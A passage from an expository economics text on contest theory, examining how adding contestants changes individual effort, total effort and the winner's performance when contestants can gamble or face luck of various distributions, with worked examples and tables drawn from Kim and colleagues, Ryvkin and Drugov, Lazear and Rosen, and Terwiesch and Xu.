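If Υ is linear, α never changes and the share is 1, so every quantile falls. If Υ is strictly convex, the share lies strictly between 0 and 1. The bottom of the winner's distribution then gets worse and the top gets better, so neither the old distribution nor the new one first-order stochastically dominates the other. In the example, going from three contestants to four lowers only 37% of the quantiles.

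A third contestant raises the winner's mean γ only if α falls by more than a tenth, and in the example it falls by 12%. The curvature of γ also matters. If γ is concave, an increase in γ in the increasing convex order carries over to performance itself. If γ is convex, the lost performances at the bottom count for more. With γ(x) = 2x² and the same Υ, the mean winning performance is 0.400 with two or three contestants and doesn't rise noticeably until a fourth joins.

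### A fixed mean and free choice of risk

At the opposite extreme from the all-pay contest, contestants can't change their average performance but can freely choose how much risk to take around it. Suppose each may choose any distribution of performance with mean m, with a lower limit of zero and no upper limit. A gambler with a stake of m in a fair casino is in this position, because a suitable rule for when to stop betting can produce any such distribution. Whitmeyer notes this equivalence between choosing a distribution and running a random process, and traces the study of contests in which players run a random process to Seel and Strack's *Gambling in Contests* (2013).

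Kim and colleagues credit the equilibrium to Myerson (1993). The chance of winning must rise in a straight line with performance over the whole range in use. If it curved upwards anywhere, contestants could gain by splitting a middling performance into a worse one and a better one with the same mean. If it curved downwards, they would gain by doing the reverse, and nobody would take the gambles that the equilibrium needs. The line starts at zero, the average chance of winning is 1/n and the average performance is m, so the slope must be 1/(n·m):

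F_n(x)^(n−1) = x/(n·m), for x between 0 and n·m.

Performance above n·m wins no more often than performance at n·m. Every gamble with mean m therefore wins at most 1/n of the time, so no contestant gains by deviating.

Each additional contestant widens the range of possible performances. With two contestants, performance is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2m. The maximum rises to 3m with three contestants and 4m with four. Because the mean stays at m, contestants offset the higher maximum with more poor performances, and the median falls from m to 0.75m and then 0.5m. A contestant with nine rivals needs an exceptional result to win, so they accept a 50% chance of performing below 0.02m.

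The winner's cdf is (x/(n·m))^(n/(n−1)), and its mean is

n²·m/(2n − 1).

The mean winning performance is 1.33m with two contestants, 1.80m with three and 2.29m with four, and in a large field each further entrant adds about 0.5m. If the original two had kept their distributions and the third had used the same one, the mean would have been only 1.50m. The contestants' response therefore adds to the benefit of the extra attempt, whereas in the all-pay contest their response more than cancels that benefit.

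Even here, entry doesn't raise every quantile of the winning performance. When a third contestant enters, the lowest 9% of the winner's quantiles fall, and the winner is more likely than before to perform below 0.59m. If performance has a ceiling, the formulas hold only while n·m is below it. Beyond that point, more contestants can't widen the range of performance.

A fixed mean belongs to the same family as the earlier examples because it corresponds to a cost Υ that becomes infinitely steep at m. The next table shows the effect, across this family, of adding a third contestant to a contest between two. In the third row, the cost of effort is its square, and contestants may choose any distribution of performance whose mean equals their effort.

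| What a distribution costs | Share of the winner's quantiles that fall | Change in mean winning performance |
|---|---|---|
| Its mean performance (as in the all-pay contest with linear cost) | 100% | −10% |
| Υ with Υ′(z) = 1 + 4z, and γ(x) = 2x | 46% | +2% |
| The square of its mean performance | 30% | +10% |
| Nothing, but its mean is fixed | 9% | +35% |

The harder it is to adjust average performance, the less an extra rival discourages contestants and the more it leads them to take risks. A research group with a fixed grant is probably close to the last row, because it can choose between safe and speculative projects but can't change its hours much. A freelance designer who decides how many hours to put into each competition, and gives up exactly those hours, is closer to the first row.

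### Choosing effort and risk together

In 1829 the Liverpool and Manchester Railway held the Rainhill Trials to find the best locomotive design. Cycloped ran on horse power and was fairly predictable. Novelty, a new type of engine, might have been very powerful but could also have failed badly. Rocket, a steam engine with several recent innovations, won. Kim and colleagues use the trials to illustrate a contest in which the choice of design matters as much as the hours of work. In their model, contestants choose an effort level and a distribution of performance around it, and only the effort has a cost.

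A contestant who wants a particular distribution of performance will produce it at the lowest expected cost. Suppose effort e costs √e and the contestant wants to perform at 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. Exerting effort of 0.5 and then gambling costs 0.707, while randomising between efforts of 0.2 and 0.8 costs 0.671 on average. With concave costs, therefore, nobody gambles, and the contest is an ordinary all-pay contest. With convex costs, a fixed effort followed by a gamble costs less.

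Costs may also be convex at low efforts and concave at high ones, perhaps because extra work becomes easier once a project has momentum. Contestants then put some probability on a single modest effort, around which they gamble, and the rest on a range of high efforts, where they don't gamble. If costs are instead concave at low efforts and convex at high ones, contestants don't gamble at low efforts, and they put the remaining probability on a single higher effort, around which they gamble. In all these cases, the least costly way to produce each performance level determines what Kim and colleagues call a virtual cost of performance, which is concave whatever the shape of the effort cost. The equilibrium performance is the same as in an all-pay contest with this virtual cost, apart from a constant that represents the contestants' surplus.

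The main theorem is that, for a given total prize, giving everything to the winner maximises expected effort if the cost curve switches between convex and concave at most once. In a 2023 draft, Kim and colleagues stated the theorem for cost functions of any shape, under mild technical conditions. In the 2025 version, they prove it only for curves with at most one such switch and conjecture the rest.

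This differs from the contest without gambles, where Fang and colleagues found that a single prize minimises effort when costs are convex. If three contestants have costs of e², splitting the prize equally between the top two raises mean effort when they can't gamble, but leaves it at 0.41 when they can. With gambling, the winner still performs better under a single prize, averaging 0.73 compared with 0.55, because contestants take bigger gambles to win it.

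Kim and colleagues also show that a single prize raises the winning performance in the increasing convex order if costs are concave, convex, or convex and then concave. For costs that are concave and then convex, they prove only that a single prize maximizes expected effort. In that case, making the prizes more unequal also changes the virtual cost, which partly offsets the direct gain in the expected best performance.

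None of these theorems covers entry, since they all compare prize schemes for a fixed number of contestants. With convex costs, equilibrium effort solves e·c′(e) = 1/n, because each contestant wins 1/n of the total prize on average however the sponsor divides it. Redividing the prize does not change this equation, but adding a contestant raises n.

The effect of entry still follows from the equilibrium, but it depends on the shape of the cost curve, whereas the prize theorem does not. If costs are concave, nobody gambles, and another contestant lowers the winning performance at every quantile. If costs are strictly convex, the cdfs of winning performance before and after entry cross, and the mean winning performance with n contestants is n²·e_n/(2n − 1), where e_n is the equilibrium effort.

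For costs of the form e^k, adding a third contestant raises mean winning performance only if k is above about 1.35. With k = 1.2, the mean falls from 0.643 with two contestants to 0.618 with four, then rises to 0.664 with ten. A sponsor who tested only one or two extra contestants could therefore conclude that adding contestants hurts performance, even though a much larger field would do better than the original two.

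The effect of a third contestant depends on the assumption that gambles are free. Kim and colleagues point out that the ordinary all-pay contest is in effect one where risk-taking is infinitely costly. With costs of e², a third contestant raises the mean winning performance if gambles are free but lowers it if they are impossible. The effect presumably changes sign at some cost of risk in between. But risk isn't obviously costly. Kim and colleagues observe that creative gambles may take extra resources, whereas in manufacturing it is usually reducing errors that costs money.

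## How luck shapes the effort response to an extra rival

In the contests discussed so far, any randomness in performance came from the contestants' own choices. Often it comes from events they don't control, such as the bankruptcy of the largest customer of a sales manager competing for promotion. When this kind of luck determines which of several equal rivals wins, an additional competitor can raise individual effort, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the luck is distributed.

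Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, set out the standard model. They wanted to explain why a vice-president's salary might triple on promotion to president, even though their skills can't have tripled overnight. They interpret the president's salary as a prize that motivates everyone in more junior jobs. In their model, a worker's lifetime output is their investment in skill plus luck. The employer observes the output but can't tell the two apart, and the worker with the highest output wins the larger salary.

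### Why only near-ties matter

Let F now stand for the cdf of one contestant's shock and f for its density, the probability per unit of performance that the shock lands close to a given level. Suppose n − 1 rivals all choose effort e_n and the remaining contestant chooses e. If that contestant's shock is x, each rival finishes lower with probability F(x + e − e_n). The contestant's expected payoff is therefore

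∫ F(x + e − e_n)^(n−1)·f(x) dx − c(e).

In a symmetric equilibrium e_n must itself be the best choice, so the derivative with respect to e must be zero at e = e_n. This gives

c′(e_n) = b_n, where b_n = ∫ f(x)·(n−1)F(x)^(n−2)·f(x) dx.

The expression (n−1)F(x)^(n−2)·f(x) is the density of the best of the n − 1 rival shocks, so b_n is the average of f at the best rival's shock. Since all efforts are equal, a little extra effort changes the result only if the contestant would otherwise have finished just behind the best rival, and b_n measures how likely that is.

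Suppose the shocks are uniform over a range of width 4. An extra 0.01 of effort helps only if the contestant's shock falls within the 0.01 below the best rival's, which happens with probability 0.01/4, or 0.0025. This probability is the same wherever in the range the best rival's shock lies, so b_n is 1/4 for any number of rivals. If effort costs e²/2, its marginal cost is e, and each contestant exerts effort of 1/4 whether there is one rival or nine.

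A contestant weighs a little more effort against the resulting increase in the chance of winning. Having nine rivals instead of one lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 10%, but that drop alone doesn't reduce the increase that extra effort brings, so it doesn't mean that effort must fall.

### Individual effort follows the density

An additional rival raises the best rival's shock at every quantile, so near-ties happen at higher levels of luck. Individual effort rises if the density of the shocks increases with their value, because a contestant is then more likely to land close to the best rival, and it falls if the density decreases. Gerchak and He proved both results in 2003, and List and co-authors later found similar patterns in a laboratory experiment.

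A rising density describes work with a natural ceiling, where most attempts come close to it and serious mishaps are rare. Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler (2019), in *A General Framework for Studying Contests*, give an example in which the density below the ceiling is proportional to e^(x/2). When the cost of effort is half the square of effort, two contestants each exert 0.25 and three each exert 0.33. Effort rises because the better of two rivals tends to finish nearer the ceiling than a single rival does, and contestants are most crowded there.

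Most familiar distributions of luck have a single peak. Ryvkin and Drugov prove that individual effort then has at most one peak as the number of contestants grows. The reason is visible in the change caused by one more contestant:

b_{n+1} − b_n = ∫ f′(x)·F(x)^(n−1)·(1 − F(x)) dx.

The density's slope, f′(x), is positive below the peak and negative above it. As n grows, the weight F(x)^(n−1)·(1 − F(x)) shifts towards higher x, where the slope is negative, so once an additional rival lowers effort, every later one does too.

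Individual effort can rise and then fall as contestants are added. In Ryvkin and Drugov's example, luck follows a skewed logistic distribution with the cdf (1 + e^(−x))^(−1/6), which has a long lower tail. With effort costs of e²/2, individual effort is 0.063 with two contestants, 0.074 with three and 0.075 with four, then falls to 0.073 with five and 0.056 with ten.

When luck is symmetric, effort is the same with two contestants as with three, as Gerchak and He also found. The higher and lower of two rivals' shocks are together two ordinary shocks, so the expected densities at the two must average to the expected density at one ordinary shock. Under symmetry, the lower shock is a mirror image of the higher one, so the two expected densities are equal and both match that average. A contestant is therefore exactly as likely to be in a near-tie with the better of two rivals as with a single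 rival. If the distribution also has a single peak and isn't flat across its whole range, effort falls with each contestant from the fourth on.

An experiment that compared only two-person and three-person contests could therefore miss the effect of competition. *How noise affects effort in tournaments* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2020) compares a triangular density, highest in the middle, with a V-shaped one, highest at the two ends. If both range from −3 to 3 and effort costs e²/2, effort is 0.222 under either density with two or three contestants. With a fourth, it falls to 0.205 under the triangular density and rises to 0.238 under the V-shaped one. Effort is then higher under the density with the higher variance, so the variance of luck is a poor guide even to the level of effort.

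### Total effort follows the hazard rate

When effort e has a cost of e²/2, each contestant exerts effort b_n and total effort is n·b_n. This total equals the density, at zero, of the winner's lead over the runner-up, so contestants exert more effort in total when a near-tie for first place is more likely.

Ryvkin and Drugov relate this to the hazard rate, h(x) = f(x)/(1 − F(x)), by rewriting the total as

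n·b_n = ∫ h(x)·n(n−1)F(x)^(n−2)·(1 − F(x))·f(x) dx.

The terms after h(x) are the density of the second-highest of the n shocks, so total effort equals the expected hazard rate at that shock. The winner's shock must exceed the runner-up's, and the hazard rate h(x) is the density just above x of a shock known to exceed x. Adding a contestant raises the second-highest shock at every quantile, so total effort rises if the hazard rate is increasing and falls if it is decreasing.

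Exponential shocks, which have density λe^(−λx) for x above zero, are the borderline case. Their hazard rate is constant at λ, so the winner's lead over the runner-up has the same distribution whatever the runner-up's shock. If λ = 1, the lead is below 0.1 in about 9.5% of contests, however many contestants there are. Total effort stays at λ as contestants are added, and each of the n contestants contributes λ/n.

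The table gives the equilibria for several kinds of luck when c(e) = e²/2. The numerical columns use uniform shocks of width w = 4, normal shocks with a standard deviation of 1, and λ = r = 1. M_n is the mean of the highest of n normal shocks.

| Shocks | Hazard rate | Effort of each | Total effort | Total with 2 | Total with 3 | Total with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, width w | Rising | 1/w | n/w | 0.50 | 0.75 | 2.50 |
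| Normal | Rising | M_n/n | M_n | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.54 |
| Gumbel, cdf exp(−e^(−rx)) | Rising | r(n−1)/n² | r(n−1)/n | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Exponential, rate λ | Constant | λ/n | λ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Heavy-tailed, cdf x/(1+x) | Falling | 2/(n(n+1)) | 2/(n+1) | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

In the last row, a third contestant lowers total effort by a quarter. That distribution's tail is so heavy that the average shock is infinite, but total effort also falls with less extreme tails. If the probability of a shock above x is x^(−a) for x above 1, adding one contestant to a field of n multiplies total effort by (n+1)/(n+1+1/a). With a = 3, where both the mean and the variance are finite, a third contestant lowers the total by 10%, and doubling an already large field lowers it by about a fifth. When luck has a heavy tail, the luckiest contestant tends to be far ahead of the second luckiest, and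 this lead grows with the size of the field, so extra effort rarely changes who wins.

The hazard rate can also rise and then fall, as with lognormal shocks. In that case, total effort has at most one peak as the field grows, so a sponsor may gain from the first few entrants and lose from later ones.

How common such luck is in real contests remains uncertain. Ryvkin and Drugov cite evidence of heavy tails in the value of inventions, demand for books at Amazon and film ratings at Netflix, but these outcomes also reflect differences in talent, effort and marketing. Studies of actual tournaments have treated luck as a nuisance and haven't estimated its distribution. The theory is therefore a good reason to doubt that more competitors always increase total effort, but researchers can't yet identify the industries where they reduce it.

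### How the cost curve changes the result

Individual effort moves in the same direction as b_n for any convex cost, but the change in total effort depends on how much individual effort moves. If marginal cost rises steeply, contestants barely adjust their effort when b_n changes, so total effort rises because there are more of them. If marginal cost is nearly flat, a small fall in b_n causes a large fall in each contestant's effort.

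Ryvkin and Drugov call a cost more convex than quadratic if c′(e)/e increases with effort e. Total effort rises with the number of contestants if the distribution of luck has an increasing hazard rate and the cost is at least as convex as a quadratic one. It falls if the hazard rate is decreasing and the cost is at most as convex as a quadratic one. In the other two combinations, the hazard rate and the cost have opposing effects, so total effort may rise or fall.

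For costs proportional to e^k, with k above 1, Ryvkin and Drugov (2019), in *The Shape of Luck and Competition in Tournaments*, give an exact test. Going from n − 1 to n contestants raises total effort, or leaves it unchanged, if and only if

b_n/b_{n−1} ≥ ((n−1)/n)^(k−1).

For exponential shocks, b_n/b_{n−1} is (n−1)/n, so total effort rises if k is above 2 and falls if k is below 2. For the heavy-tailed shocks in the table, a third contestant raises total effort only if costs are steeper, with k above about 2.7. With these shocks and costs of e³/3, total effort is √(2n/(n+1)), which rises from 1.15 with two contestants to 1.22 with three and approaches 1.41 as the field grows. Heavy tails alone therefore don't guarantee that entry lowers total effort.

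Light tails do not guarantee that another contestant raises total effort. Whenever another contestant lowers b_n, total effort also falls if k is close enough to 1. In an example by Ryvkin and Drugov, shocks lie between 0 and 1 with the cdf x^(3/4), so no shock can be extreme. A third contestant still lowers total effort if k is below about 1.55.

### The Tullock contest as a special case

Much of what economists believe about the effects of the number of contestants comes from the Tullock contest. In this model, a contestant's chance of winning is e^r divided by the sum of every contestant's e^r, where e is effort. The formula has no explicit term for luck, but a rank-order tournament with one particular kind of luck produces exactly the same formula.

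Suppose performance is effort multiplied by a positive random factor X with cdf exp(−x^(−r)). A contestant with effort e and factor x beats a rival with effort e_j if the rival's factor is below xe/e_j, which has probability exp(−x^(−r)·(e_j/e)^r). Multiplying these probabilities over all rivals gives exp(−x^(−r)·S), where S is the sum of the terms (e_j/e)^r. Because X^(−r) has an exponential distribution with mean 1, averaging over it gives a chance of winning of 1/(1 + S), which is the Tullock formula.

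Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. The logarithm of performance is the logarithm of effort plus a shock with the Gumbel distribution, which has a single peak and a longer upper tail than lower tail. Raising log effort by one small unit raises effort by e such units, so the equilibrium condition becomes e·c′(e) = b_n. For Gumbel shocks,

b_n = r(n−1)·∫ u^(n−1)·(−ln u) du = r(n−1)/n²,

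with the integral running from 0 to 1. If costs are linear, c′(e) = 1 and each contestant exerts r(n−1)/n². A tournament with additive Gumbel shocks and costs of e²/2 has the same effort, because its marginal cost is e.

As a Tullock contest grows, each contestant's effort falls and total effort rises. Both effects depend on the Gumbel distribution of luck, and neither holds for competition in general. Individual effort falls because the upper part of the Gumbel density declines, which makes near-ties rarer for each contestant. Total effort rises because the Gumbel hazard rate increases.

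An extra rival discourages effort whenever a contestant's chance of winning is g(e) divided by the sum of such terms for all contestants, where g is any increasing function. At equal efforts, the marginal benefit of effort is (g′(e)/g(e))·(n−1)/n². The number of contestants affects this benefit only through (n−1)/n², which falls from 1/4 to 2/9 to 3/16 as n rises from 2 to 3 to 4. No choice of g can therefore reproduce the constant individual effort of the uniform case or the rising effort under a ceiling. A researcher who fits such a formula to data assumes the discouragement effect in advance.

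### When the equilibrium breaks down

The condition c′(e_n) = b_n rules out gains only from small changes in effort, and only to a first approximation, so the calculated effort may not be an equilibrium. Lazear and Rosen warn that "contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor", because with too little luck a contestant can gain by choosing a different effort level from the others.

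Uniform shocks show exactly where the problem begins. With costs of e²/2 each contestant is supposed to exert 1/w. Cutting effort by a small amount u saves u/w − u²/2 in costs. It lowers the chance of winning by about u/w − (n−1)u²/(2w²). The net gain is

(u²/2)·((n−1)/w² − 1),

which is positive if n − 1 exceeds w². With shocks of width 4, contestants therefore exert 1/4 each in a field of up to 17, but with 18 of them that effort is no longer an equilibrium. Total effort can't keep growing in proportion to the field, as the formula n/w might suggest.

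Ryvkin and Drugov give general sufficient conditions for the equilibrium to exist and be unique. The slope of marginal cost must exceed a threshold that depends on the height and steepness of the shocks' density, and the expected cost must not exceed the prize. Stretching the shocks by a factor s divides the threshold by s², so more luck makes the conditions easier to meet. More contestants make them harder to meet. *Robust Tournaments* (2025) instead restricts the distributions of luck and proves that each tournament then has a single equilibrium, in which everyone chooses the same fixed effort.

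Contestants must also prefer competing to doing nothing. This requires a cost c(e_n) of at most 1/n, and dividing the equilibrium condition by this requirement gives

n·b_n ≤ c′(e_n)/c(e_n).

The left-hand side is again the expected hazard rate at the second-highest shock. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026) considers contests so large that no individual affects the performance needed to win. It makes a similar comparison, between the hazard rate at the winning threshold and c′/c, to distinguish contests in which everyone takes part from those in which some stay out.

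In a Tullock contest with linear costs, the requirement becomes r ≤ n/(n−1). If r = 1.8, two contestants can each exert 0.45 for an even chance of the prize. With three, the formula gives 0.4 each, which is more than a one-third chance of the prize is worth. Some contestants must then randomise or stay out, so the formula cannot be used to compare two contestants with three. Additive Gumbel shocks and costs of e²/2 lead to the same effort formula, but an effort of 0.4 then costs only 0.08, so the equilibrium with three contestants survives.

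### Unequal rivals, shared luck and effort that changes luck

The assumption that contestants are identical matters less with two competitors than with three. Bastani and colleagues show that two contestants with different distributions of luck or ability, but the same costs, can still choose equal effort. This is because a little more effort changes the winner only in a near-tie, and both contestants face the same chance of one. Suppose the stronger contestant's shock is uniform between 1 and 5 and the weaker one's is uniform between 0 and 4. At equal efforts, the marginal benefit of effort is 3/16 for both.

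Adding a third contestant identical to the weaker one raises the stronger contestant's marginal benefit to 15/64, because the better of two weak rivals is more often close enough for extra effort to change who wins. Each weaker contestant's marginal benefit stays at 3/16. Equal effort is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and a single number can't describe how effort responds to entry. When contestants differ in their costs or in how much they value the prize, the models that *Player strength and effort in contests* reviews consistently predict more effort from the stronger side, even without a third contestant.

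The effort formulas assume independent shocks, but they also hold when some luck affects everyone equally, because that luck cancels out of the ranking. If a recession lowers every salesperson's results by the same amount, f is the density of the remaining, individual luck. A firm that estimated luck from the whole year-to-year variation in sales would therefore tend to overstate the part that matters for effort. Common shocks are also a reason to hold a tournament. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* shows that when workers dislike risk, the best individual contracts outperform the best tournament if there is no common shock, but the tournament does better if the common shock is variable enough. Luck that only some contestants share is harder to analyze. If an entrant has exactly the same luck as one incumbent, whichever of the two works slightly harder always beats the other, and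 their rivalry resembles an all-pay contest.

The assumption that effort doesn't alter the distribution of luck matters more. Lazear and Rosen note that nearly all their results for two contestants also hold if luck multiplies effort instead of adding to it, but the effect of an extra rival can change. Bastani and colleagues show that this effect depends on the density of luck multiplied by the amount of luck that a unit of effort can replace. When luck multiplies effort, that amount is luck divided by effort (x/e), so effort is worth most to contestants who are already lucky.

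When luck is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, effort e costs e⁴, and luck multiplies effort, the equilibrium condition is 4e⁴ = (n−1)/n. Individual effort then rises from 0.59 with two contestants to 0.64 with three and 0.66 with four. If the same luck were added to effort instead, extra rivals would leave individual effort unchanged. More rivals make it more likely that only a very lucky contestant can win, and when luck is a multiplier, each hour of work produces more for that contestant. The response to entry therefore depends on whether luck resembles a windfall, which is worth the same however hard a contestant works, or a good idea, which is worth more to someone who works on it.

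## When the best of more lucky draws is better

If a committee misjudges six candidates at random, luck helps decide who gets promoted, but the firm gains nothing from it. The winner's value to the firm depends only on effort, so an extra candidate affects that value only by changing effort. In an innovation contest, the sponsor benefits from luck as well as effort, as when a chemist stumbles on a better catalyst. Ryvkin and Drugov call such luck productive. When luck is productive, an additional contestant may lower everyone's effort and still improve the winning performance.

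### The entry test with productive luck

If n identical contestants all choose effort e_n, and F is the cdf of each one's shock, the winning performance has the cdf F(x − e_n)^n. Setting this equal to u gives the winner's u quantile:

Q_n(u) = e_n + F^(−1)(u^(1/n)).

One more contestant therefore raises the winning performance in first-order stochastic dominance if, for every u between 0 and 1,

F^(−1)(u^(1/(n+1))) − F^(−1)(u^(1/n)) ≥ e_n − e_{n+1}.

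The left-hand side is the gain from the extra draw, which usually varies with u. The right-hand side is the fall in effort, which is the same at every quantile.

Uniform shocks always pass this test, because the number of rivals doesn't affect effort as long as the equilibrium exists. With shocks between 0 and 4 and effort costs of e²/2, a third contestant raises the 0.1 quantile of winning performance by 0.59, the median by 0.35 and the 0.99 quantile by less than 0.01. The gain shrinks to zero at both ends of the range, but it doesn't have to offset any loss of effort.

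If shocks have an upper limit and effort falls, the highest quantiles of the winner's performance must fall too, because an extra draw can't exceed the limit. Likewise, if shocks have a lower limit, the lowest quantiles must fall. With triangular shocks between −3 and 3, for example, the drop in effort when a fourth contestant joins lowers the best possible performance from 3.222 to 3.205. But only the top 0.3% of quantiles and a negligible share at the bottom fall.

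Normal shocks have no upper limit, but they fail the test at the top once there are at least three contestants. Far into the upper tail, the gain from adding a draw to n others is about ln((n+1)/n) divided by the hazard rate. The normal hazard rate grows without bound, so this gain shrinks to zero while the loss from lower effort stays the same. The drop matters more when luck varies less. With a standard deviation of 1, a fourth contestant lowers only quantiles more than eleven standard deviations above average luck. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it lowers the top 1.7% of the winner's quantiles.

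The table compares the gain and the loss from adding a contestant to a field of n when effort costs e²/2. M_n is again the mean of the highest of n standard normal shocks.

| Shocks | Fall in effort | Gain at the lowest quantiles | Gain at the highest quantiles | Quantiles that fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | Approaches 0 | Approaches 0 | None |
| Normal, standard deviation 1, n ≥ 3 | M_n/n − M_{n+1}/(n+1) | Grows without limit | Approaches 0 | The highest |
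| Gumbel, cdf exp(−e^(−rx)) | r(n²−n−1)/(n²(n+1)²) | ln((n+1)/n)/r | ln((n+1)/n)/r | All or none |
| Exponential, rate λ | λ/(n(n+1)) | Approaches 0 | Approaches ln((n+1)/n)/λ | The lowest |
| Heavy-tailed, cdf x/(1+x) | 4/(n(n+1)(n+2)) | Approaches 0 | Grows without limit | The lowest |

The heavy-tailed case shows that total effort may be a poor guide to the winner's performance. Adding a third contestant lowers total effort by a quarter but raises the winner's performance at all but the lowest 1% of quantiles. The heavy tail makes near-ties rare, but it also makes an extra draw valuable.

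### A range in which every quantile falls

Gumbel shocks are unusually convenient because the best of n has the same distribution as a single shock, shifted upwards. Raising exp(−e^(−rx)) to the power n gives exp(−n·e^(−rx)), which is the original cdf moved to the right by (ln n)/r. With effort costs of e²/2, each contestant exerts r(n−1)/n², so the whole distribution of the winning performance moves with

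r(n−1)/n² + (ln n)/r.

| Contestants | Effort, r = 3 | Shift in the best shock | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.231 | 0.981 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.366 | 1.033 |
| 4 | 0.563 | 0.462 | 1.025 |
| 5 | 0.480 | 0.536 | 1.016 |
| 6 | 0.417 | 0.597 | 1.014 |
| 7 | 0.367 | 0.649 | 1.016 |
| 10 | 0.270 | 0.768 | 1.038 |

As the number of contestants rises from three to six, each additional contestant lowers the winning performance at every quantile. A sponsor who can attract at most nine contestants should admit three, whatever minimum quality the sponsor needs. The winner does not do better than with three contestants until there are ten.

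Ryvkin and Drugov plot this example, with r = 3 and the same cost, to show that expected best performance can fall over a range before it rises. They check directly that the equilibrium exists at every point they plot. Because Gumbel luck shifts the whole distribution, when the mean falls, the distribution also falls in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance.

The decline is easy to miss, though. Going from three to six contestants moves the distribution down by 0.019, while a single shock has a standard deviation of 0.43. The chance that the winner exceeds 1.5 falls only from 21.8% to 20.8%. Effort drops by more than a third, but better luck makes up for almost all of it.

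The decline also requires effort to matter unusually much relative to luck. A larger r means less variable shocks, and no additional contestant lowers the winning performance unless r exceeds about 2.85. At r = 3, making the shocks just over 5% more spread out would remove the decline. A third contestant would lower the winning performance only if r were above 3.82, but the equilibrium would no longer exist there, because a contestant in a field of three could gain by changing effort slightly. Comparing fields of two and three therefore can't reveal the decline in this model.

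### The same effort, multiplied by luck

The Tullock contest with linear costs has the same effort formula, but its winner behaves differently if performance is effort multiplied by luck. Suppose r = 1, so that the luck factor has the cdf exp(−1/x). The best of n such factors has the cdf exp(−n/x), which is the distribution of a single factor multiplied by n. The winning performance is therefore distributed as one luck factor multiplied by

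n·(n−1)/n² = (n−1)/n.

This scale is 1/2 with two contestants, 2/3 with three and 5/6 with six. Each additional contestant raises every quantile of the winning performance, and the median rises from 0.72 to 0.96 when a third joins. Going from three contestants to six cuts individual effort by 37.5%, as in the additive example. But it also doubles the best luck factor, so the winning performance rises by a quarter.

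For other values of r, the scale is r(n−1)/n² multiplied by n^(1/r). If r is at most 1, the scale always rises with n. If r is above 1, it would eventually fall, but only in fields larger than r/(r−1). In fields that large, the usual equilibrium, in which all contestants exert the same effort, no longer exists because each contestant would expect a loss. So in a Tullock contest with linear costs and productive luck, an additional contestant raises the winning performance as long as that equilibrium still exists.

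Researchers can't distinguish the two cases by measuring only effort or only who wins. They also need to know what the sponsor receives when a contestant is lucky.

### A higher mean with a worse bottom

Exponential shocks give a result between these extremes. With effort costs of e²/2, each contestant exerts λ/n. The mean of the highest shock is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/λ, so the mean winning performance is

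λ/n + (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)/λ.

Adding one more contestant changes this by

(n − λ²)/(λ·n(n+1)),

which is positive if n exceeds λ². The equilibrium itself requires almost the same thing. If a contestant cuts effort by a small amount d, the chance of winning falls from 1/n to e^(−λd)/n, and the cost falls by λd/n − d²/2. The net gain is approximately

(d²/2)·(λ²/n − 1).

A contestant therefore gains by cutting effort if λ² is greater than n. So whenever the original contest has an equilibrium of this kind, adding another contestant raises the mean winning performance, except in the borderline case n = λ².

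The lowest quantiles still fall. The lowest possible shock is zero for any number of contestants, so near the bottom of the distribution the extra draw does almost nothing to offset the drop in effort. If λ = 1, a third contestant raises the winner's mean performance from 2.00 to 2.17 and lowers only the bottom 2% of quantiles. If λ = 1.4, the mean rises by only 0.005 and the bottom 36% of quantiles fall. In both cases the cdfs cross once, and the larger contest has the higher mean and the higher upper quantiles, so it is higher in the increasing convex order.

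More luck generally favours entry. With quadratic costs, stretching the shocks by a factor s multiplies the gain from an extra draw by s and divides the loss of effort by s. But the gain still falls to zero at any finite end of the shock distribution, so if entry lowers winning performance there, more luck can shrink that loss but not remove it.

Making a contest riskier doesn't always help the sponsor. Ryvkin and Drugov show that expected best performance can fall and then rise as luck increases. With two contestants and uniform shocks of width w centred on zero, the expected best performance is 1/w + w/6. It is 0.92 at a width of 1.5, falls to 0.82 at about 2.45 and returns to 0.92 at a width of 4. A sponsor can therefore do better with either a fairly predictable task, which elicits hard work, or a risky one, which produces a good lucky draw, than with something in between.

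### The case for open innovation contests

These trade-offs began to matter in practice when companies started posting research problems to outsiders. InnoCentive, an intermediary for such contests, offered its clients' problems to about 95,000 registered scientists in the mid-2000s, typically for awards of $10,000 to $50,000. Earlier economic theory had advised sponsors to restrict entry, possibly to two contestants. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, argued that this advice neglects the value of diverse solutions. They pointed out that an R&D department would rather have one outstanding idea and a hundred bad ones than 101 good ones.

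In their model, a sponsor values a weighted combination of the best solution and the average solution. Contestants, whom they call solvers, know how many rivals they have, and each unit of effort costs them the same amount. Performance combines expertise, effort and luck. Because the general case is hard to solve, Terwiesch and Xu separately analyse kinds of project in which only some of these vary.

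Ideation projects, such as designing a logo, have equally able solvers who can't predict the sponsor's taste. Effort e adds θ·ln e to performance, and taste adds a Gumbel shock with scale μ. Each solver's effort is proportional to (n−1)/n², so the winner's quantiles all move with

θ·ln((n−1)/n²) + μ·ln n.

Terwiesch and Xu conclude that free entry is always best for these projects if the sponsor cares only about the best solution. Their result differs from the example in which three contestants outperform six, even though both models have Gumbel luck, because effort affects performance differently. Taking exponentials turns the ideation model into effort multiplied by luck, which is the Tullock contest with r = θ/μ. Solvers would stop breaking even before an additional one could lower the winning performance. In the additive example, performance rises in proportion to effort, and rising marginal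 costs keep each contestant's total cost low enough for all six to take part. Each spends 0.087 on effort for a one-in-six chance of a prize worth 1.

In trial-and-error projects, such as the search for a pill that reduces grey hair, solvers run as many experiments as they choose and submit their best result. Each experiment is equally likely to be the winning one, so a solver's chance of winning is their share of all experiments. If the prize would pay for 120 experiments, two solvers run 30 each, or 60 in total. Three run about 27 each, or 80 in total, and four run 22.5 each, or 90 in total. As the number of solvers grows, each runs fewer experiments but the total rises, so the sponsor gets the best of more draws.

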